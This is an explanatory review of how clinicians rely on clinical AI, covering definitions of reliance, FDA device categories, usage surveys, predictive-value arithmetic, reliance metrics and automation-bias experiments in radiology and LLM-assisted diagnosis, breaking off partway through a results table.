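# Reliance on AI in high-stakes clinical decisions: appropriateness, efficiency and monitoring

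## What it means for a clinician to rely on AI

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that turns patient data, such as a scan, a blood result or a written history, into a diagnosis, risk score or suggested treatment that a clinician can act on. Most of it uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from large numbers of past cases. Clinicians who consult such software often have to act without being able to tell whether its output for that patient is right.

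Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the problem with Bob, a fictional lung specialist in a busy city hospital. Bob needs to know whether a chest X-ray shows COVID-19. He has his own reading of the image and a prediction from the hospital's AI system for that task. Where the two differ, he must choose which one will guide the diagnosis and treatment.

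Ferrario grants that this two-way choice may look too simple, but defends it as a fair model of many decisions doctors make with AI. However, it leaves out ordering another test, which a doctor in doubt would often do.

### Reliance, use, belief and delegation

Ferrario adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition of reliance, in which relying on something to do a job means acting on the supposition that it will do it. This covers people's reliance on ticket sellers, microwave doors and tides. Under this definition, a clinician relies on an AI when they treat a patient on the supposition that its output is good enough for the decision at hand.

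Using AI is broader than relying on it. Bob can run the image through the software, look at the result and go with his own reading, in which case he has used the software without relying on it. Ferrario's wording is slightly inconsistent on this point. In one passage, the "reliance relation" starts as soon as Bob consults the system, whatever he does next; in another, relying means acting on the AI's prediction instead of one's own. The narrower sense is more useful for studying clinicians because it lets researchers compare the AI's prediction with the clinician's own.

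Reliance does not require belief either. Ferrario quotes the philosopher Richard Holton, who held that relying on an event requires only planning on the supposition that it will happen, whether or not one believes it will. Bob might put the chance of COVID-19 at 40% after a positive reading and still isolate the patient, because an unnecessary night in a side room would do little harm compared with an outbreak on the ward. He might also believe a reading but refuse to act on it until the laboratory test comes back.

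Accepting an AI's output means agreeing with it, which a doctor can do without relying on it. If a doctor has already diagnosed COVID-19 and the AI then gives the same diagnosis, the doctor will accept it but would have chosen the same treatment without it. Hospital records of how often doctors agree with an AI therefore overstate how often they rely on it.

Delegating means handing over a task. When Bob consults the system, he delegates computing a prediction but makes the diagnosis himself. If the software also ordered the antiviral drug without Bob authorising it for this patient, he would be delegating an action as well, which is a much larger handover.

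### Four kinds of tool

Bob's software is an image detector. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has separate names for several versions of such software, including "triage and notification" and "detection and diagnosis" (FDA, 2025). These versions differ in what a doctor relies on them for. A detection program marks a spot for the radiologist to look at, and a diagnostic program suggests what the spot is. A triage program moves urgent-looking scans up the queue. If it wrongly passes over a scan, that scan waits longer, and nobody notices the error as it happens.

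Risk-scoring programs use the vital signs, laboratory results and history in a patient's record to estimate the probability that the patient will develop a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They send an alert when the probability crosses a threshold. Staff who come to expect these alerts also rely on their absence, which is harder to check than an alert because there is nothing to read.

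Large language models (LLMs), which are AIs trained on text, can give doctors prose answers to open clinical questions, such as which antibiotic suits a patient with failing kidneys. Treatment recommenders are narrower tools that propose a drug or a dose. A prose answer is harder to accept or reject than a label because it may contain a dozen claims, one of them wrong.

Some AI systems take clinical actions themselves. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* gives as examples software that prescribes medication or starts a set of clinical orders. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, released a governance framework for such "agentic" systems in October 2026. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* describes the framework as a non-binding set of questions about evidence, oversight and accountability.

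The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images, including LLMs. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency places the independence of software on a continuum, with a risk score for future heart disease at one end and an instruction to seek emergency care at the other. A chatbot can move along this continuum within a single conversation, first giving information and later giving instructions.

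### How many clinicians use it, and what patients want

Nearly all American clinicians now use AI for some part of their work. In *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, Thompson (2026) reported in November on two surveys by the polling firm Gallup and the health policy group West Health. Of 1,007 clinicians, 89% had used AI for work in the past year and 20% had received formal training in it. Primary care doctors used AI mostly to look up information, 78% about medications and 76% about symptoms and conditions, but 53% had also used it to review patients' test results or images.

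The AMA's own figure is lower. AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covers 1,692 physicians who answered in January and February, reports a headline figure of 81%, but that counts "awareness or use". The share who had built at least one AI application into their practice was 72%, up from 48% in 2024. The most common application was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. Most physicians are therefore not yet in Bob's situation, although a summary of the standard of care can determine a treatment as much as an X-ray reading can.

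The two surveys probably describe much the same situation on training, although they seem to clash because 73% of the AMA's physicians had received some. The AMA counted training from any source, including employers and AI companies, and only 11% of those with any training had received "a lot". *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a survey by Doximity, a company that sells AI tools to doctors, in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily. Doximity has an interest in that number, but it is in line with the others.

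The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices is another measure of scale. The agency revised the list on 4 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). Later that month, Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, put the total at 1,614 devices, including 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiology. None of them used an LLM or any other generative AI, so the list omits the kind of tool that doctors now consult for medical knowledge. The FDA regulates only a subset of health care AI as medical devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026).

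A place on the list also does not show that a device helps patients. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, generally without new clinical trials. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every device on the list up to December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. A clinician who wants to know whether relying on a given device helps patients will usually find no trial to consult.

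In the Gallup survey of 5,330 adults, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or overrule them, but only 9% were comfortable with no review by a doctor. For medical images, 53% were comfortable with AI reviewing them subject to a doctor's override, 52% with a doctor reviewing them with some help from AI, and 13% with no doctor involved. Patients seem to care little whether the AI or the doctor leads the review, as long as a clinician can step in. Doctors underestimate this tolerance, since only 36% thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could overrule.

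Despite its title, Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that 60% of 3,488 adults were uncomfortable with AI in tasks like diagnosis and treatment. The wording of the questions probably explains most of this apparent contradiction. When Pew included a final human review as an answer option, 47% were open to AI making a diagnosis with that review, another 3% were open to AI doing so alone, and 41% wanted no AI in diagnosis.

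Many patients do not know whether AI has been used in their care. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 16% of adults said their providers had ever used AI in their care, and 46% were not sure. In the same survey, 72% said it was extremely or very important that providers tell them when AI is used.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

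The FDA's discussion paper has a second axis alongside independence, the severity of harm if someone relies on a wrong output. Besides severity, a decision's stakes depend on whether it can be reversed, how much time there is, and whether the truth is known when the clinician has to decide.

Stroke treatment has all four. A drug that dissolves clots can save brain tissue, but only within a few hours. If the stroke comes from a bleed, the same drug can kill, and nobody can take back a dose. The doctor must decide from a scan, and perhaps an AI reading of it, without time to see how the patient develops.

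The problem of reliance arises because the clinician does not know the right answer. As Ferrario points out, if it were available, there would be no need for the AI. Bob can get closer to it with further examinations, colleagues' opinions or past data, but each of these takes time or other resources, and most are unavailable in an emergency. Sometimes the right answer is never found. A patient treated for a disease she did not have may recover on her own, and her recovery will look like proof that the reading was right.

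The stakes therefore depend more on the decision than on the tool. A chest X-ray reading matters little if a laboratory test will replace it within the hour, but a great deal if it is the only reason for sending a breathless patient home. The user also matters. The FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, since patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable, and it raises a similar question about generalists and specialists.

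### What a positive reading is worth

Manufacturers usually describe a detector's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it correctly flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. To interpret a positive reading, Bob instead needs the positive predictive value, which is the chance that a patient with a positive reading has the disease. The negative predictive value is the chance that a patient with a negative reading is free of the disease.

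Suppose Bob's software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 1,000 patients have an X-ray. The results depend heavily on how many of the patients are ill.

| | 100 of 1,000 have COVID-19 | 10 of 1,000 have COVID-19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill, positive reading | 90 | 9 |
| Ill, negative reading | 10 | 1 |
| Not ill, positive reading | 90 | 99 |
| Not ill, negative reading | 810 | 891 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 180 = 50% | 9 of 108 = 8% |
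| Negative predictive value | 810 of 820 = 99% | 891 of 892 = 99.9% |

The software is the same in both columns and gets 90% of all cases right in each. Yet a positive reading is a coin toss in the first column and wrong eleven times out of twelve in the second, because the healthy patients so outnumber the ill that even a small rate of false alarms swamps the true ones. In general, with *p* for the share of patients who are ill:

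positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

*p* reflects what Bob knows about the patient. If this patient has a fever and an infected spouse, and half of such patients have COVID-19, the same positive reading is right 90% of the time (assuming the software's error rates hold in that group). The software's "90% accurate" label is therefore a poor guide to whether he should follow a particular reading.

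### Three expectations

Ferrario proposes that a clinician's reliance on AI should be appropriate, efficient and calibrated. Reliance is appropriate if the clinician follows the AI when it is right and their own judgement when the AI is wrong. It is efficient if they do this without wasting time, attention or other resources on checking. It is calibrated if they have correctly assessed the AI's capabilities and therefore rely on it as far as those capabilities warrant.

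Ferrario argues that reliance goes bad if appropriateness, efficiency or monitoring is missing. Without appropriateness, the patient is harmed directly, by getting the wrong treatment or missing the right one. This can happen even when the clinician knows the tool well. Bob may know that half of the positive readings are false but not whether this one is.

Bob does not meet the expectation of efficiency. In Ferrario's story he follows the right readings and rejects the wrong ones, but he rereads the system's documentation repeatedly, compares it with the latest research, interrupts colleagues on their rounds for second opinions and has a data engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues do equally well with far less effort. Ferrario worries that a doctor who puts this much effort into every reading will tire and be unable to keep up the quality for long. In a busy hospital, it also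 takes time away from other patients.

A doctor who lacks calibration may do well for a while by luck. Suppose a colleague of Bob's follows every reading because the software looks polished. As long as the software happens to be right, his record is as good as Bob's and he spends less time on it. If the hospital then buys a new scanner and the error rate climbs, he keeps following every reading. A doctor can just as easily make the opposite mistake and ignore a good tool because of one memorable failure.

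Ferrario derives these expectations by reflecting on what people want when they rely on something, and does not test whether clinicians hold them. The expectations can conflict in the short run, because a doctor must spend time checking a tool to learn what it can do. Bob's hours with his special interface are reasonable if he learns enough from them to check less next year.

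## Appropriate reliance: following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Ferrario's first expectation is that clinicians follow an AI when it is right and their own judgement when it is wrong. To check this, researchers need to know what a doctor would have decided alone, so most have the doctor judge the case unaided first, then see the AI's advice and decide whether to change the answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this design. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people, so researchers have tested these measures mostly on non-experts.

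### Eight outcomes and two measures

A case with only two possible answers, such as COVID-19 or not, can turn out in eight ways. The table lists them, with invented counts for a doctor who reads 200 chest X-rays with an AI's help.

| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Doctor rightly switches | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 8 |
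| Right | Wrong | Right | Doctor rightly holds firm | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Right | Right | Both right from the start | 150 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both wrong throughout | 10 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Doctor abandons a shared right answer | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Doctor abandons a shared wrong answer | 0 |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures from the first four rows. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the doctor switched, among those where the first judgement was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the doctor kept the first judgement, among those where it was right and the advice was wrong.

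relative AI reliance = 16 / (16 + 8) = 0.67

relative self-reliance = 10 / (10 + 6) = 0.63

The last four rows play no part because the doctor and the AI agreed at the outset, and agreement alone does not show reliance.

Leaving these cases out changes the results a lot. An older method, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of the 22 experiments, counts every case. By that method, the doctor in the example ends up with the AI's answer in 166 of the 174 cases where it is right (95%) and rejects it in only 10 of the 26 where it is wrong (38%), and so seems to accept almost any advice. But the doctor already had the right answer in 150 of those 166 cases, and in 10 of the 16 cases where the doctor accepted wrong advice, ignoring the AI would not have helped.

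A plain agreement rate is an even worse measure. The doctor's final answer matches the AI's in 182 of 200 cases, or 91%, but this figure mixes good switches, bad switches and coincidence. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in real data from four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely between the studies.

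When there are more than two possible answers, the doctor and the AI can also both be wrong but give different answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of reliance on LLMs, therefore classifies reliance by whether following the advice would have improved the answer. By this measure, someone who swaps one wrong answer for another has over-relied, even though the switch did not make their answer worse.

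### Why one number is not enough

A doctor who always switches to the AI's advice gets a perfect score on relative AI reliance, and one who never switches gets a perfect score on relative self-reliance. A doctor who follows the AI in a random 70% of disagreements will score about 0.7 on the first measure and 0.3 on the second. The two scores add up to about 1 for any doctor who switches at random, whatever the rate, so a sum above 1 suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong. The doctor in the earlier example has a sum of 1.29.

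By this check, Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment gives little evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance 0.72. The researchers took the second number as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. However, the two add up to only 1.02, and people who kept their first answer about 70% of the time regardless of the advice would have scored almost the same. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the figures were 0.39 and 0.69, which add up to 1.08, so people were perhaps slightly better at telling right advice from wrong.

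Combining the measures into one score can also hide where an improvement comes from, which matters to a hospital worried about doctors following bad advice. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But participants did not get better at overriding wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them.

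### What the pair gains

In the example, the doctor alone is right in 166 cases (83%) and the AI alone in 174 (87%). Together they get 176 right (88%). Perfect reliance would get 190 right (95%), since neither is right in the other 10.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the pair outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. The doctor passes this test by two cases, despite following wrong advice 6 times and rejecting right advice 8 times. This is a more lenient standard than Ferrario's, and whether a doctor meets it depends heavily on the software. If *a* is the number of cases in which only the AI is right and *b* the number in which only the doctor is right, then:

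pair's score − AI's score = (relative self-reliance × *b*) − (1 − relative AI reliance) × *a*

Here that is 10 − 8 = 2. Now suppose the hospital buys better software, so that only the AI is right in 30 cases and only the doctor in 4. If the doctor's scores on the two measures stay the same, the doctor corrects the AI's errors in two or three cases but gets ten wrong by rejecting right advice. The pair now does worse than the AI alone, and reliance has become "inappropriate" even though the doctor is as good as before at telling right advice from wrong.

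The measures also don't account for the doctor's own skill. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is right. Both rely on it almost perfectly, yet Avery ends up at 82% and Blake at 55%. Patients would naturally much prefer to have a doctor like Avery read their scans, but a reliance score would not help them choose.

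*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes following the AI too often or too rarely overall from following it in the wrong cases. The doctor in the example disagrees with the AI 40 times and follows it in 22 of those cases, close to the ideal of 24. A doctor who also followed it 22 times but always picked the right cases would get 188 of the 200 X-rays right. The doctor in the example gets 14 fewer right than perfect reliance would allow, 2 from following the AI too rarely and 12 from following it in the wrong cases, so telling this doctor to trust the AI more or less would help little.

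Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available evidence but still gets some cases wrong. Perfect reliance would be an unfair benchmark because it requires knowing the answer.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

Ferrario accepts that appropriate reliance can be accidental. A doctor who tosses a coin whenever the AI disagrees with them will sometimes follow right advice, and those cases will count as appropriate reliance.

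The opposite problem is more troubling. For Bob's patient with a fever and an infected spouse, a positive reading is right 90% of the time. If Bob follows the reading and the patient turns out to have something else, the table records over-reliance. Suppose he then follows a positive reading for a patient from a group in which only 1% are ill, and knows of no other evidence of COVID-19. Such readings are right about 8% of the time, but if this patient happens to be ill, the table records appropriate reliance. Most people would say Bob decided well the first time and badly the second.

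Fok and Weld distinguish "outcome-graded" from "strategy-graded" reliance. Reliance is appropriate under the first standard if the advice followed was correct, and under the second if the person follows the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. They prefer the second standard, partly because the first can class one of two identical decisions as appropriate and the other as inappropriate. For example, two patients may have X-rays and histories that no doctor could tell apart, and the AI may give the same reading for both. If only one has COVID-19, following the AI was appropriate by outcome for one patient and not for the other.

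A doctor deciding whether to follow the AI's advice can start with its past accuracy, but one who uses nothing else will either always follow the AI or never follow it, and so cannot outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgment. Fok and Weld suggest also using the features of the case and the direction of the advice. For example, a doctor who knows that the software rarely raises a false alarm but often misses disease can accept its positive readings and check its negative ones more carefully.

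The doctor also has to consider how harmful a mistake would be. Guo and colleagues score decisions by their expected payoff, so if the doctor and the AI are equally likely to be right and their errors would be equally harmful, it hardly matters whose judgment the doctor follows. But in stroke, a doctor who suspects a bleed may reasonably withhold the clot-dissolving drug even if the AI detects no bleed and is usually right, because giving the drug to a patient who is bleeding could be fatal.

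The evidence-based standard seems better for judging a single decision, and it is closer to how courts assess negligence. But it requires someone to estimate how likely the doctor and the AI each were to be right about that patient, which is often impossible. A doctor can also find good reasons afterwards for almost any choice. Outcomes are much easier to count, and luck tends to even out over many cases. Even then, a doctor who reasons flawlessly will score below 1 on both measures because, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge, people cannot detect errors that follow no pattern.

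### Right advice and unhelpful care

Appropriate reliance is also different from appropriate care. In the 1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a method for deciding which patients should have a given procedure. A panel of experts reviews the evidence and rates the procedure from 1 to 9 for each type of patient. Under this method, a procedure is appropriate if its expected health benefit exceeds its expected harm by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost.

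An AI can be right about the diagnosis and still lead to care that fails this test. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding who arrives at the emergency department short of breath. A CT scan shows a small clot in a minor lung artery. Doctors usually treat lung clots with blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. The evidence on whether treatment helps with clots this small is mixed, and guidelines leave the decision to the doctor.

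Suppose the doctor had missed the clot and the AI pointed it out. The doctor looks again, agrees and prescribes a full dose of blood thinners, as for any lung clot. In the table this is a clear success, because the doctor switched from a wrong judgement to the right advice. But suppose, for illustration, that for every 100 such patients, blood thinners prevent one dangerous clot and cause three equally dangerous bleeds. Acting on the correct finding would then leave these patients worse off on average.

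The mistake is to treat "is there a clot?" and "should this patient have blood thinners?" as one question. Rejecting the AI's finding would not fix this, since the clot is there. A hospital that measures only whether doctors accept correct findings will miss this mistake, which can happen more often as the software finds more small clots.

### Taking part of the advice

In the table, a doctor either follows the advice or does not. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that assuming this leads researchers to misjudge clinical AI. Doctors may follow part of a recommendation, or get an idea from it and do something else. The AI may also have a different role in the hospital than in the experiment. Doctors in a study will weigh advice that they would ignore on the ward, where it appears after they have placed the order.

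The most interesting objection from Sivaraman and colleagues is that wrong advice can still help a patient. An AI's wrong diagnosis might lead a doctor to run a test or see the patient again sooner, and the patient might benefit. An experiment that asks only for a diagnosis would count this doctor as misled. The objection is fair, but tests prompted by false alarms also take time and can do harm. Sivaraman and colleagues also mention benefits unrelated to the decision itself, such as using an AI's explanation to talk a patient through a treatment. Their position paper does not measure how often any of this distorts results.

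*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence on partial use. The researchers asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four sepsis cases each, shown on screen and drawn from real hospital records. In three of the four cases, clinicians saw advice from a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. No one knows the best treatment for such a patient at a given hour, so the researchers could not score the advice as right or wrong. Instead, they compared the clinicians' choices with the AI's recommendation, the treatment the patient had received, and what most senior doctors in the study chose unaided.

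The clinicians made the same choice as the AI on both treatments about 42% of the time when they saw its advice, and 33% of the time when they did not. On these figures the AI had little influence, but the recordings gave a more varied picture:

- Seven clinicians ignored the AI in every decision.
- Twelve "negotiated", accepting some parts of its advice and rejecting or postponing others. Even they went their own way in half of their decisions.
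- Three either followed the advice fully or ignored it, depending on how sure they were.
- Two accepted at least part of it every time.

One of the negotiators did not much object to the small vasopressor dose that the AI recommended, but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. The table has no row for this case, and whether the doctor relied on the AI may depend on how the patient responds. Another negotiator was happy to let the AI set the amount of fluid once they agreed on the general plan, because it meant one less decision to make.

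The researchers consider negotiation the closest of these patterns to appropriate reliance when no right answer is known. That is plausible, because the negotiators saw several reasonable options and overrode the AI for reasons specific to the patient. However, each clinician decided which parts of the AI's output to believe, which could make care less consistent, and the study could not show whether patients would have done better. The researchers had also picked cases in which the AI departed from common practice, so there was probably more to negotiate than in routine use.

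### Learning from disagreement

If doctors can use advice without obeying it, a disagreement with the AI may be useful in itself. Pozzi and colleagues develop this argument by adding a hypothetical AI treatment recommender to their lung clot case. It recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor, Parker, wants to give none and monitor the patient closely.

Pozzi and colleagues criticise three common proposals for such situations. The first is to defer to the AI because it is more accurate or has learned from many experts. But the AI in their example may have no record that the patient looks well, or that earlier bad experiences have made the patient afraid of blood thinners. The second is to let the doctor overrule the AI. Many guidelines require this option, but they usually don't specify when the doctor should use it. The third, from the philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia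 Nagel, is to get a second opinion from another doctor when the AI and the doctor disagree over a diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues object that this takes time and may only add a third view. The objection about time is not very convincing in their own example, since Parker thinks the patient is stable enough to go without treatment.

Their alternative is to ask where the disagreement comes from. The AI and the doctor may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or disagree about how important it is to avoid a clot compared with a bleed. Parker might then examine the patient again, repeat a test or settle on a short course of blood thinners. The intensive care clinicians had similar instincts. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluids, the next step would be to go to the bedside, raise the patient's legs and do an ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help.

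In the 200 X-rays, the doctor is wrong far more often when the AI disagrees. When the two agree, they are right in 150 of 160 cases, or 94%. When they disagree, the doctor's first judgement is right in only 16 of 40. Those disagreements are a fifth of all cases but contain 24 of the doctor's 34 errors, so a doctor with time to recheck only some of the X-rays should start with those 40.

When a doctor and an AI are both wrong, their agreement can make the doctor more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues borrow the term "false confirmation" for such cases. The example contains 10 of them, and Kempt and Nagel's rule would catch none. If the doctor and the AI made their errors independently, one would expect only 4 or 5. An AI that learned from doctors' diagnoses may well make the same mistakes they do, in which case its agreement is weaker evidence that a diagnosis is right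 than its accuracy suggests.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can handle every disagreement. They are probably right, but this leaves doctors with little guidance. A compromise is not always safer. For example, a short course of blood thinners might still cause a bleed while doing little about a clot that needed full treatment. Disagreement is a good reason to look at the case again, but the choice depends on the expected benefits and harms for that patient.

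### Where the measures still work

Even Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but in more realistic settings, for example by letting radiologists write a diagnosis in their own words instead of accepting or rejecting a label.

Schemmer and colleagues' two measures work best when the AI and the doctor answer the same question, the doctor either accepts the AI's answer in full or rejects it, and later evidence shows who was right. Diagnosing a skin lesion that is then biopsied is a good example. For sepsis treatment, it makes more sense to compare patient outcomes when doctors have the AI and when they don't, as some of the intensive care clinicians suggested.

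Even in suitable cases, the measures need a lot of data. The doctor's relative self-reliance of 0.63 comes from 16 of the 200 X-rays, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.85. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 either side of the estimate would take about 90 such cases, or more than 1,100 X-rays at the same rate. The doctor would also have to record a first judgement on each X-ray before seeing the AI's answer.

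## Over-reliance and under-reliance in experiments with clinicians

Waiting for an AI to make enough mistakes to study takes a long time, so many researchers show clinicians deliberately wrong advice, sometimes attributed to an AI that does not exist. They then count how often the clinicians follow it.

### Commission, omission and their causes

Over-reliance includes errors of commission and errors of omission. A clinician makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, for example by ordering a biopsy because the software marked a harmless spot. An error of omission means missing something because the AI did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes a scan as clear but would have found a small tumour without the software.

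Errors of omission, in which a clinician misses something the AI failed to flag, are harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, as well as when it made a wrong suggestion. Researchers know more about errors of commission, in which a clinician follows visible wrong advice, because most of the experiments with detailed numbers test this kind of error.

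Sánchez discusses several possible causes of over-reliance. One is anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgement towards it. Another is workload, because tired or hurried doctors check less. If the developer, the hospital and the doctor share responsibility, each may also assume that someone else has checked. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch suggested that users who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. LLMs may also encourage over-reliance because their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. This is plausible, but Sánchez treats it as untested.

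Several causes probably act together. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for changing a mammogram reading after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, the standard rating of what a mammogram shows, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI, and other changes had no clear reason. When they changed only their confidence in the reading, the main reason was trust in the AI. People can't always explain accurately why they changed their minds, but the results suggest that AI advice sometimes leads doctors to re-examine the image and sometimes only reassures them.

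### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Much of the recent discussion starts from an experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, helped by suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system but were chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

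| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy with right suggestion | Accuracy with wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI suggested the right BI-RADS category, but it made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong. The most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, still got over half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also much more likely to follow a suggested category that was too high. Clinicians use the category to help decide what to do next, so one that is too high can lead to needless tests.

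The experiment can't show how many right judgements the radiologists gave up, because they saw a suggestion with every mammogram. They would have misread some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions even without the AI, since they got about a fifth wrong when the suggestion was right. The 60-point fall in accuracy among inexperienced readers combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

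A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) with and without AI. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience seems to have protected these readers more than it protected Dratsch's radiologists, although nine people are too few to say how much more.

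### Doctors who had learned to question an LLM

Training is an obvious response to these results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to word requests and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and left the recommendations unaltered for the rest.

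Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the supporting reasoning and the proposed next steps. Physicians averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). On the top diagnosis alone, it was 18 points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the other three were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors would be about 28 points on average.

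The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by bad advice after a 20-hour course, even when they are free to ignore the advice. Because no untrained physicians took part, it does not show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors do worse with an LLM that is wrong half the time than with none.

### Evidence that contradicts the AI

The participants in these experiments did not see patients' outcomes. Doctors on a ward often do, so one might expect them to notice when a tool's predictions keep failing. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments, published in July as *Doctors vs. Algorithms*.

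The 223 physicians in two experiments were recruited online and had been in practice for 11 to 13 years on average. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. Both groups had the same chance of recovery, so the labels didn't predict who would recover. The drug worked moderately well in the first experiment and had no effect in the second.

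| | Drug that works | Drug that does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with / without drug | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Share treated, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 78% |
| Share treated, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
| True effectiveness (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Judged effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

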